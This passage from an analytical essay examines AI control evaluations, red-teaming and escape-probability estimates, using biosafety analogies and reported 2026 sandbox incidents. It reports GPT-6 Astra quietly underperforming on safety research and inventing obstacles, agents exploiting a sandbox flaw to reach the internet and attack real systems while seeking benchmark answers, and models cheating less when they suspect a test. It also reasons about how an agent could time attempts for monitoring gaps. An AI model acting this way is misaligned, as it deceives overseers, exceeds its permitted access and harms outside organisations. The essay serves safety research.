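METR nevertheless concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. The researcher had planned in private, and METR judged that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do much of their planning in text that a monitor can read. The conclusion therefore depends on models continuing to plan in text, and on that text accurately reflecting their plans.

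## When a red team is a poor stand-in for a scheming model

In METR's exercise at Anthropic, a person played the model, and METR then had to judge whether a real model could have done the same. Every control evaluation requires such a judgement, because the result depends on the red team's skill and effort as well as on the safeguards. Even a strong red team may miss a way around the safeguards, work in a setting that differs from real use, or test for the wrong danger.

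### Ability

The control argument depends on a red team that is at least as good as the model at defeating the safeguards. Human experts easily met that standard when models were poor at long technical tasks. Current models outperform people in some domains, including parts of mathematics and the search for software flaws, but their abilities are uneven. A model may plan worse than a security engineer and still find a way past the safeguards that the engineer would miss, because it can read far more code. The red team therefore has to match the model at the specific tasks needed to defeat the safeguards, rather than in average ability.

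An AI red team can also go out of date. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built to be hard to break into. The institute told each model to take control of the network's research section and gave it no further guidance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. Anyone who had used GPT-5.6 Sol as the red team could have concluded that the network would withstand an AI attacker, and would have been wrong once the newer models arrived.

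Zero Energy had automated protection but no staff responding to alarms, so the test was not a full control evaluation. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. This makes it harder to judge how strong the network was, but matters less for comparing the models, provided they all faced the same network.

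The best reply to the ability objection is that a red team can make up for a modest gap in skill with full knowledge of the safeguards, extra time and repeated attempts. The team also risks nothing when an attempt fails, whereas a scheming model may permanently lose its access after one failure. These advantages help less if nobody on the team can do a necessary task at all, because extra time mostly helps people with tasks they can already do slowly.

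Repeated attempts are cheap when the red team is an AI. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a hundred runs would cost roughly $17,000. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI already tests its own containment this way, with teams of its strongest models continuously trying to reach the live internet from its research systems, cross security boundaries or contact agents from which they should be isolated. This largely answers the ability objection, since the attackers are about as capable as the models the system has to contain. The test is less informative when a new model is stronger than any on the team, and it works only if the attacking models really try to break containment.

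### Effort

Human red teamers may not try either. Staff may not want to delay a release, and a contractor on a flat fee has little reason to keep looking after the first few days. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes the red team's motivation an explicit claim that the developer has to defend.

Clymer and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical developer that wants to show that its AI assistant will not help people cause large-scale harm. Red team members try to get the assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each member succeeds with for the time spent. The safety case requires the members to be, on average, more competent than a novice attacker, and to have competitive resources and good incentives. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience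 and less than $30,000 to spend.

Besides running its own red team, the developer in the example pays outsiders who report weaknesses, and it buys weaknesses on black markets if they become cheap enough that a novice might afford them. The red team keeps working after release because the number of attackers may grow.

A control evaluation has a harder standard to meet than a test against novices. When testing against novices, a company can hire people who are more able than they are, and outsiders' reports help it check whether its own team missed anything. But it may not be able to hire anyone more able than its best model at every relevant task, and it has no similar outside source of information about scheming models' plans.

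### GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research

AI red teams avoid the problem of conflicting loyalties among staff, but they may do worse work than they are capable of. In November 2026 OpenAI published a study showing that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research than on comparable tasks, often without telling the user.

On safety tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI first noticed this behaviour on 20 August. One researcher's project, which used Astra to evaluate sabotage by models, made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

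To test the pattern, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with technically identical code, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. Researchers graded the work against a checklist that the model could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

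OpenAI next removed certain transcripts to see how much of the difference remained.

| Transcripts that OpenAI kept | Gap between the two framings |
|---|---|
| All of them | 6 percentage points |
| Those without an explicit refusal | 5 points |
| Those also without a stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Those also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Removing transcripts that contained refusals or stated decisions to withhold help closed little of the gap. Most of it disappeared only when OpenAI also removed every transcript whose reasoning text, the notes a model writes while working on a problem, contained even a brief ethical doubt. This links the doubts to the poor work but does not prove they caused it, because the transcripts with doubts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

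OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation for the gap, which is consistent with the gap widening by half when the model was instructed to be careful. The company searched a large body of reasoning text and found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities, trying to influence decisions about its deployment or strategically obstructing safety research. It could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down. The gap had grown from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which graders score the model's many attempts at tasks. In some tests, one of these graders gave higher scores to quietly reduced help than to either open refusal or full help, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the gap.

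Researchers disagreed about how sinister the behaviour was. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who thought the model was merely uncomfortable with work such as training other models to misbehave. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that an aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help.

Red teaming means attacking safeguards, so it could easily raise the same doubts. OpenAI described a case in which Astra was assisting with an experiment that trained a model to avoid monitoring. Astra noticed a code fix that might let the experiment continue but didn't disclose it. A red team that behaved like this, whatever its motive, would fail more often than it should, and the safeguards would look stronger than they were. The study measured coding work, though, so nobody can use its figures to correct an attack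 success rate.

The behaviour is also hard to notice in daily use. When OpenAI employees used Astra in their work, the model wrote down a decision to secretly withhold help in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures are probably too low, because in the experiment most of the gap remained in transcripts where the model wrote down no such decision. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the early sessions as misalignment.

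In a steriliser test, an untreated spore strip shows whether the test could have detected a failure. A red team needs an equivalent. Evaluators could plant flaws of known difficulty in a copy of the sandbox and check that the red team finds them. If the team misses flaws it should find, its failure to break out of the real sandbox is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. A model on the red team could still report the planted flaws and hold back on others, so it would help to add human attackers and models from another developer, which are less likely to hold back on the same flaws.

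### Coverage

Even a capable and determined red team can miss a route. After a BSL-4 failure test, operators know how the suite responded that day to every failure on the list. The list may leave out something important, as happened with the drains at Pirbright, but anyone can read it and argue about what is missing.

A red team has no such list to finish. If an agent can choose among 30 actions at each of ten steps, there are 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, possible sequences. A team that makes 200 attempts will try almost none of them. Most are pointless, and a good team starts with the promising ones, so its coverage is much better than this arithmetic suggests. But nobody knows how many promising sequences exist, or what share of them the team has tried.

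Two red teams working separately can provide a rough estimate, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The estimated total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The teams have found 14 different flaws between them, so about one remains undiscovered. If both teams had found only two of the same flaws, the estimated total would be 60, with 40 undiscovered. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find, so it will undercount flaws that only a model would notice. It also gives no estimate when neither team finds any flaws, which is the result a developer most hopes to report.

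OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for very long tasks behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The new tests should catch similar failures in future models, but they were available only after the first failures had happened.

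OpenAI wrote in December 2026 that it wants models to behave well in "far more situations than we can ever test". According to *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина, OpenAI now combines fixed tests, observation of real use and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. The company said that these agents' findings depend on their access and resources, and do not show how common a problem is in real use. Outside testers found gaps in developers' monitoring in 2026. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) reports that a monitor's measured performance can vary with the red team's approach.

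Defenders of control evaluations can reply that the argument only has to show that the model is unlikely to find a route and use it before the safeguards stop it, not that no route exists. A scheming model has to search too, often with less information than the red team had, and a monitor may notice the search. This is a good reply when the red team is clearly the stronger attacker. If the model may be stronger, the red team's failure to find a route is much weaker evidence that the model would fail too.

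### Realism

A test result carries over to real use only if the test resembles real use. The sandbox and monitor should be the ones the company will run, with the same settings, and the people who review alarms should behave as they normally do. But if a test mixes 200 attacks with 6,000 ordinary tasks, a reviewer who checks everything will see an attack about once in every 31 transcripts. In an ordinary month the same reviewer may see none, and their attention will slip. Announced drills in laboratories have the same weakness.

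Most discussion of realism is about whether the model suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure does not measure how often the model was sure of this, or how often the suspicion affected its behavior.

Anthropic has tried to measure that more directly, using tools that examine a model's internal activity. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or of whether it made the model look better or worse.

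A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it tended to cheat, then added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the added line was far more obvious than the clues in most tests. Still, an evaluator who saw only the 7% would have badly underestimated how often the model cheats when it isn't told it is being tested.

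This undermines a propensity test because suspicion can change the choice that the test measures. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. METR thought that test awareness might have weakened the results, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Redwood Research argues more generally that a clean assessment is poor evidence if the model could have evaded detection. It suggests measuring the abilities that evasion would require, such as noticing a test, before deciding how much to trust the assessment.

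A control evaluation is less affected when a model detects that it is being tested, because the red team decides whether to attack. A person playing the model already knows it is a test. A model instructed to attack may also detect the test, but that gives it no reason to behave well. Even if Mythos 5.2 had identified with certainty that all of the UK institute's cases were tests, that alone would not invalidate an evaluation in which a red team controlled the model's actions.

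A model's suspicion that it is being tested can still distort the other measurements. The model may attack less skilfully than it could. It may also take unusual care on ordinary tasks and set off fewer false alarms than it would in real use. An AI monitor that suspects a test may be more vigilant than usual. If the attacking model mentions the test in its reasoning text, the monitor may recognise the attack from that remark alone, which would make the catch rate too high.

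Evaluators can respond by making their tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and looked for sabotage of safety research. The models did little better than chance at telling transcripts of the simulation from those of real use. But those models were older than Mythos 5.2, and the 96% result suggests that the same level of realism may not work on newer models. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. Anthropic accepts that its measures of test awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

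For *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, universities and other organisations. They disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence. They also disagreed about whether control measures will be enough to prevent harm, or whether developers will need stronger evidence beforehand that the model is aligned.

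### Relevance

A control evaluation may overstate the danger, since it assumes a hostile model and most models may not be hostile. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra shows how much a model's abilities can differ from its inclinations. When OpenAI instructed models of this class to evade monitoring, they could get past monitors that read their reasoning text. In OpenAI's alignment tests, however, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A control evaluation does not take that into account. A developer who relied on control evaluations alone might pay for extra reviewers and accept more false alarms to guard against something the model would never have tried.

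The reply is that this overstatement is deliberate. A developer could reduce it with evidence about the model's inclinations, but that evidence comes largely from tests that are less trustworthy when the model is suspected of scheming. The downsides of caution are also easier to measure than the model's aims, because evaluators can count false alarms and unfinished tasks.

An agent can also cause harm without scheming, for example by deleting the wrong database because it misread an instruction. Some safeguards, such as a sandbox that blocks access to the database, work equally well whatever the agent intends. But a monitor that looks for deception may miss an honest mistake, and a red team playing a schemer will not produce the mistakes that a confused agent makes. Specified-failure tests could produce them if evaluators gave the agent an ambiguous instruction or a broken tool.

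### Wentworth's criticism of control research

John Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that scheming is a small part of the danger from AI. Control research deals with scheming by early AI systems, which would be roughly at human level and useful enough to speed up research. Wentworth thought 2% to 20% was a sensible range for the chance that one of these systems would scheme successfully, but he expected most of the danger to come with later superintelligence, which would far exceed people.

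In the failure he considered most typical, a company asks its early AI how to make superintelligence safe. Without any deceit, the AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company cannot safely test the answer, because that would mean building the dangerous system. Its researchers believe they have solved the problem and go ahead. The outcome would be the same even if the early AI passed every control evaluation.

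Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, replied that Wentworth had described the main limitations reasonably, but was unconvinced that control should get less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thought it robustly useful to stop early systems from escaping or from sabotaging research on a massive scale. He also counted getting useful research out of scheming models as part of control, though he accepted that the field had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found their central disagreement without debating it. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

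One reader of *The Case Against AI Control Research* illustrated the dispute with invented numbers. In this example, early systems carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 99% risk, so the chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If a billion dollars spent on control halves the first risk, the chance rises to 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95%. If the same money spent on alignment lowers the second risk to 98%, the chance rises to 0.90 × 0.02, or 1.8%. The reader concluded that both were worth funding. But on these figures, spending on alignment increases the chance of survival by 18 times as much as spending on control, which supports Wentworth's priorities, though not abandoning control.

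Other readers disagreed about the side effects of control. Some thought it would give more time to solve the harder problem. Another worried that preventing small disasters would remove the warnings that might have made people cautious.

The Astra study partly supports both sides. The model's safety research suffered without any evidence of scheming, as Wentworth might have predicted. But Astra also gave less help than it could have, whereas his "slop" comes from a system that does its work badly but convincingly. OpenAI measured the gap by comparing matched tasks. A control evaluation that counted only attacks on the safeguards would have missed it.

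Wentworth's criticism has less force against containment claims, because they are narrower than the hopes people attach to control research. An agent that delivers mistaken research through a permitted channel has not escaped its sandbox, so the containment claim can be true even if the research misleads everyone who reads it.

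## From test results to a probability of escape

The last value to specify in a containment claim is p, the highest probability of escape that the claim allows. Neither a passed fan test nor a red team's failure to get out of a sandbox is enough to determine p. Evaluators also need to know how often failures or escape attempts will happen in real use, and how likely the safeguards are to fail together.

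### Building a release rate from component failures

Risk assessors often use an event tree for laboratories. They start with something going wrong, trace whether each safeguard then works or fails, and multiply the probabilities along each branch that ends in a release.

As an invented example, the exhaust fan of a BSL-4 suite stops once a year on average. The spare fan fails to start one time in 100, and the interlock that should then stop the supply fan also fails one time in 100. Air escapes only if both fail, so the expected rate is

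1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or once in 10,000 years. The annual failure test provides very little evidence for these inputs. A spare fan that failed one time in 20 would still have a 60% chance of passing ten annual tests in a row. Assessors therefore have to take failure rates from records of similar equipment, and rates of human error from studies of similar work.

The multiplication is also valid only if the two failures are independent. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, gives a standard bound for cases where nobody knows whether they are. The probability that two safeguards both fail can be as high as the smaller of their separate failure probabilities. In the example, a release could therefore happen as often as once in 100 years instead of once in 10,000. It would happen that often if one faulty controller ran both the spare fan and the interlock,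 so that they always failed together.

### Two estimates for one laboratory

The US Department of Homeland Security planned the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, to study foot-and-mouth and other animal diseases. The United States had not allowed research on live foot-and-mouth virus on its mainland since 1937, and about 10% of the country's cattle lived within 200 miles of the site. Congress withheld construction money until the department had assessed the risk and the National Research Council had reviewed the assessment.

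The department's 2010 assessment called the risk "extremely low" compared with the risk of the virus arriving from elsewhere. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* pointed out that the assessors had not added up the risk over the facility's expected 50-year life. Their figures implied a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and cause an infection, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. A revised assessment in 2012 put that chance at about 0.11%.

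The two percentages describe different events, at least as *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* words them in the National Research Council's review of the revised version.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A release of the virus that causes an infection and an outbreak | An accidental release of the virus |
| What the figure covers | The two riskiest scenarios: virus leaving on contaminated objects, or with a worker who wore no respirator | 142 events, including tornadoes and earthquakes |
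| Chance over 50 years | Nearly 70% | About 0.11% |
| Chance per year, if constant | About 2.4%, or 1 in 42 | About 0.002%, or 1 in 46,000 |

Not every release infects an animal, so on this wording the 2012 figure covers a broader event and is still far lower.

The yearly figures come from a constant-rate model. If the chance of the event is r in every year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is

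P = 1 − (1 − r)^50

which gives r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/50). Between the two assessments, r fell by a factor of about 1,100. A constant rate is a simplification, because new staff may make more mistakes in the first years and pipes and seals wear out in later ones.

Part of the fall reflects a better building design. The 2010 assessment was based on a design that was 15% complete, and the later assessment was based on one that was 65% complete. According to the Department of Homeland Security, the newer design had fully redundant systems for exhaust air and other waste. *Economic Assessment of FMDv Releases from the National Bio and Agro Defense Facility* (Pendell, Marsh and colleagues, 2015) reports that the wind speed the building had to withstand rose from 90 to 228 miles per hour.

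In 2012, the assessors also started assuming that everyone working with infected animals would wear a respirator. The scenario of a worker without one had contributed about half of the 70%, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Accident Event Modeling* (2012). The council questioned the new assumption because researchers at several foot-and-mouth institutes had concluded that respirators were unnecessary. It also questioned the assessors' low failure rate for respirators. A published study had found a rate of about 25% when they fitted poorly, but the assessors used a tenth of that because the facility would require a good fit.

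The council also thought the assessors had assumed a virus concentration at least 100 times too low for the most common daily laboratory procedure. It objected that they had treated all events as independent, and equipment as either fully working or completely failed, although a filter or steriliser can work badly without setting off an alarm.

When assessors multiply optimistic inputs, the errors multiply too. If three factors are each ten times too low, the result is 1,000 times too low. Correcting an error of that size would turn 1 in 46,000 into 1 in 46, almost the 2010 rate. This is only an illustration, since the council did not produce its own estimate.

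Some of the errors overstated the risk. The council thought the 2012 assessors had overestimated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes. The assessors considered these about 20 times as likely to cause a release as the facility's everyday operations. By that ratio, all the accidents that people and equipment might cause in normal work would together have only about a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a release. Yet the 2010 assessors and both of the council's committees had regarded human error as a major risk, and in 2010 it was considered the most likely cause of a release.

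The historical record also makes the 2012 figure hard to believe. Pendell and colleagues cite 14 known or suspected releases of foot-and-mouth virus from laboratories worldwide over 50 years. At a rate of 1 in 46,000 a year, we would expect that many releases only if about 13,000 laboratories had operated for the whole period, and far fewer than that handle the virus. Many of the laboratories were older and less well protected than the Kansas design, so the record cannot provide a rate for the new building. But it suggests that claiming such a low risk requires much better evidence than the assessors had.

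The 2010 figure was unreliable too. The assessors had left out the daily washing of animal pens, which can throw virus into the air and add to the load on the filters. The council thought the true risk might be well above 70%, though this was for an early design, which the department later improved. In 2012 the council concluded that the revised assessment was still not an adequate basis for judging the risk. It considered the building's design sound, however, and stressed that the problems with the assessment did not imply otherwise.

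### The rule of three

A control evaluation can provide a number more directly, because a red team can make hundreds of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is

(1 − q)^n

Evaluators who see no successes can ask how high q could be before such a clean result became surprising. The usual threshold is 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

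Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −2.996. For small q, ln(1 − q) is approximately −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 300 escape attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the probability of escape is about 1% per attempt. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial.

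The 1% is the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible, and the true rate may be far lower. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one in 20 such tests would end without a success. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that people easily confuse confidence in a claim with a probability inside the claim, and compares the problem to judging how much to trust a weather forecast.

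Small tests can easily miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to eight sets of prompts that test whether a model will produce harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers to one in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of completing a set of 313 without giving any. The largest set had 2,100 prompts, but ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 at the 5% threshold takes about 2,995 prompts with no harmful answers.

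About 3,000 attempts may be affordable when the red team is an AI. At $168 each, as in GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against Zero Energy, they would cost about $500,000. It is harder to ensure that the attempts are independent and resemble what a scheming model would do.

A clean result may also come from a weak red team. *R-BED* recommends running the same test with the safeguard on and off. If 240 of 300 attempts succeed with the safeguard off and none succeed with it on, the evaluators know that the attempts could succeed and that the safeguard stopped them. If none succeed either way, the test provides no evidence that the safeguard works.

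### Repeated attempts

A bound of 1% per attempt sounds reassuring until the agent can try many times. If the true rate is 1% and nothing stops the agent from trying again, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.634

or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is 95%. To keep the total below 1% over 100 attempts, the rate per attempt would have to be about one in 10,000, and establishing that with the rule of three would take 30,000 clean attempts.

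The same problem of scale affects ordinary use, since developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests and then deploy it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn more from tests in which nothing went wrong. Two requests may both produce a safe answer even if one has a one in 100 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other a one in a million chance. The paper estimates this chance for each request and finds that the highest chances rise in a regular pattern as the number of requests grows. It then extends the pattern to a much larger number of requests.

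Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasting method assumes that requests in the test and in real use come from the same source, and the misuse experiments covered attackers who do not adapt. The method is therefore better suited to forecasting rare mistakes than the behavior of a scheming model.

### How detection changes the total

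An agent that risks being caught cannot count on 100 attempts. Consider a case in which each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding unseen and a 50% chance of being caught, and being caught ends the matter. The remaining 49% of attempts fail without anyone noticing, and the agent can try again. If E is its chance of eventually succeeding, then

E = 0.01 + 0.49 × E

so E = 0.01 / 0.51, or about 2%. The agent is in a race between success and detection, and detection is 50 times as likely to come first. The general formula is s / (s + c), where s is the chance of unseen success and c the chance of being caught.

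| Chance of catching each attempt | Agent's eventual chance of success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0% | 100%, given unlimited attempts |

Even a fairly unreliable monitor therefore makes a large difference, but this depends on what the company does after an alarm. If reviewers wrongly dismiss half of the real alarms, the chance of catching an attempt falls from 50% to 25%, and the agent's chance of success rises to 3.8%. Balesni and colleagues warn that some safeguards may deal with suspicious behaviour without a person ever looking at it. Many failed attempts could then go unnoticed, and the agent could keep trying.

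The chance of escape also depends on whether an alarm stops every copy of the model or only the one it catches. If a company runs 100 copies and shuts down only the copy it catches, each of the others still has its own 2% chance of escaping, and the chance that at least one escapes is about 86%. If the first alarm immediately stops every copy, the total stays at about 2%.

### When the bound fails

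The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent, but a red team's attempts often resemble each other. If 300 attempts are minor variations on ten ideas, they may provide little more evidence than ten independent attempts, for which the exact upper bound is 26%. If a sandbox always responds in the same way, running the same attempt 300 times provides no more evidence than running it once.

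Safeguards can also share a fault. Perhaps one sandbox in 100 is misconfigured and lets every attempt through, while the other 99 let none through. A red team that makes all 300 attempts in one sound sandbox will see no successes, however many faulty ones the company runs. It would have to spread its attempts over many sandboxes to have a good chance of finding a faulty one. Detecting failed attempts does not help either, because the first attempt in a faulty sandbox succeeds.

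The timing of an attempt can matter even more. If monitoring is down 1% of the time and any attempt made then succeeds, attempts at random moments will succeed about 1% of the time. But an agent that can tell when monitoring is down can wait until then and succeed on its first attempt.

Waiting causes a different problem in propensity tests. Balesni and colleagues describe a model that takes only one in 10,000 of the good opportunities it sees. It would have a 97% chance of taking none in a test with 300 opportunities, but a 95% chance of taking at least one in 30,000 opportunities in real use. A control evaluation avoids this problem, though the red team may still choose different moments to act than the model would.

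The bound is also an average over the strategies that the red team tried. If 300 failed attempts are split equally among ten strategies, each strategy was tried 30 times, and the upper bound on its success rate is about 9.5%. A scheming model would use the strategy it thought most likely to work rather than pick one of the ten at random, and it could use an eleventh, for which the test gives no bound.

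Statisticians can estimate the chance of meeting a kind of failure that has not yet appeared. Roughly, they divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials, so six such kinds in 3,000 sessions suggest a 0.2% chance that the next session will show a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance. The researchers checked the bound by repeatedly drawing 3,000 random sessions from 4,961 recorded ones, for which they could calculate the true chance. Random sampling is reasonable for an agent's honest mistakes, which occur during ordinary work, but it would miss a strategy that a scheming model is saving for later.

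Laboratory risk estimates also fail when safeguards depend on each other, though here the dependence usually comes from a shared cause. One power cut can stop several fans, and a contractor who tests two filters badly can leave both leaking. Human errors can also coincide, as when a short-staffed team skips an inspection and mishandles waste in the same week. The National Research Council criticised the Kansas assessors for ignoring such links. Engineers can look for common causes in wiring diagrams, maintenance records and staff rotas. They can then give the spare fan its own controller or send a different contractor to test the second filter.

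Separating the safeguards in this way also helps against an AI agent, but it does not make their failures independent. If a sandbox fails to stop 1% of a red team's attempts and a monitor misses 10% of the attempts, multiplying the two rates gives a 0.1% chance that both fail. But an agent that understands both safeguards will look for a route that defeats both, so without evidence to the contrary the developer should use the upper bound of 1%. Even that figure applies only to the attempts the red team made.

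A laboratory employee with bad intentions could likewise wait for a night when the alarm is off. Both Kansas assessments excluded deliberate acts, so neither the 70% nor the 0.11% includes that risk.

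## What each kind of test would have caught in the 2026 AI containment failures

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. All three had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. But they had arranged internet access differently, and those differences largely determine which kind of test would have caught the problem.

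| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Meant to be closed, but open by mistake | Closed, except through one internal service | Open on purpose |
| How the agents got online | They used the open connection | They exploited a flaw that nobody knew about | They used the connection they had been given |
| Would a laboratory-style check have caught it? | Yes | It would have missed the flaw, but might have exposed the reliance on one service | No, because the setup matched its design |
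| Would a red team attacking the sandbox have caught it? | Yes, at greater risk | Possibly | No, because the agents did not need to escape |

The last two rows are judgements about what would have happened, and there is a case against each of them.

### An open connection that both companies thought was closed

OpenAI disclosed its incident first, on 21 July, and Anthropic responded by reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four had the same target, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

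Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for security risks, had built the test environments. Each model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, and both companies believed this, but the connection was open. The models went online and attacked real systems with basic, well-known methods, mostly describing those systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data.

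In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. The first review had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

A laboratory-style check would have caught the open connection before any model ran. A technician requests an outside web page from inside the sandbox, and if the page loads, the sandbox fails the check. Anthropic acknowledged in July that carefully validating all internet access paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In September it wrote that it believed the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

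A technician can find an open connection at the first attempt, whether or not a model has ever used it. Watching ordinary runs would have been a poor substitute for this check. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, 300 trial runs would have had less than a 3% chance of producing one. Someone who read a random 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six runs.

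A red team told to get online would also have found the connection quickly, since nothing blocked it. But a capable model that attacks its sandbox while the internet is unexpectedly reachable could cause the incident the test is meant to prevent, so it is safer to check the connection before the test.

Irregular's experience is an argument against relying on such checks. The company normally confirms that the fictional names in its tests do not match real businesses, but it missed a little-known website whose name matched one of them, and several models later attacked that site. A check also depends on the parties agreeing on what is required. Irregular considers controlled internet access critical for some realistic tests, and Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. A technician checking the sandbox against a specification that allowed internet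 access would have passed it.

This objection is weaker than it looks because the requirement was already written down. The models' instructions stated that there was no internet access, so checking the network against them would have been enough. The drains at Pirbright had likewise counted as part of the barrier, though apparently nobody had inspected them properly.

One check might have protected several developers. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also ran the environments involved in an incident that Meta disclosed and in a separate one with OpenAI's models.

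### A flaw that nobody knew about

OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet connection. Agents could install software through an internal service, which had limited internet access for that purpose. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had found a previously unknown vulnerability in this service and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox.

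A fixed checklist would have missed the flaw, because nobody knew to list it. Inspectors could have confirmed that the direct connection was closed, that the service was running the intended version and that its known faults had been repaired, and the agents would still have had a way out.

Laboratory operators can test what happens when a fan fails without knowing what would cause the failure. OpenAI could similarly have assumed that an attacker had taken over the internal service, then traced what that attacker could reach. This might have shown how heavily containment depended on one piece of software, even if no one found the flaw in it. OpenAI has since built controls intended to prevent a single compromised service from opening a route to the internet on its own.

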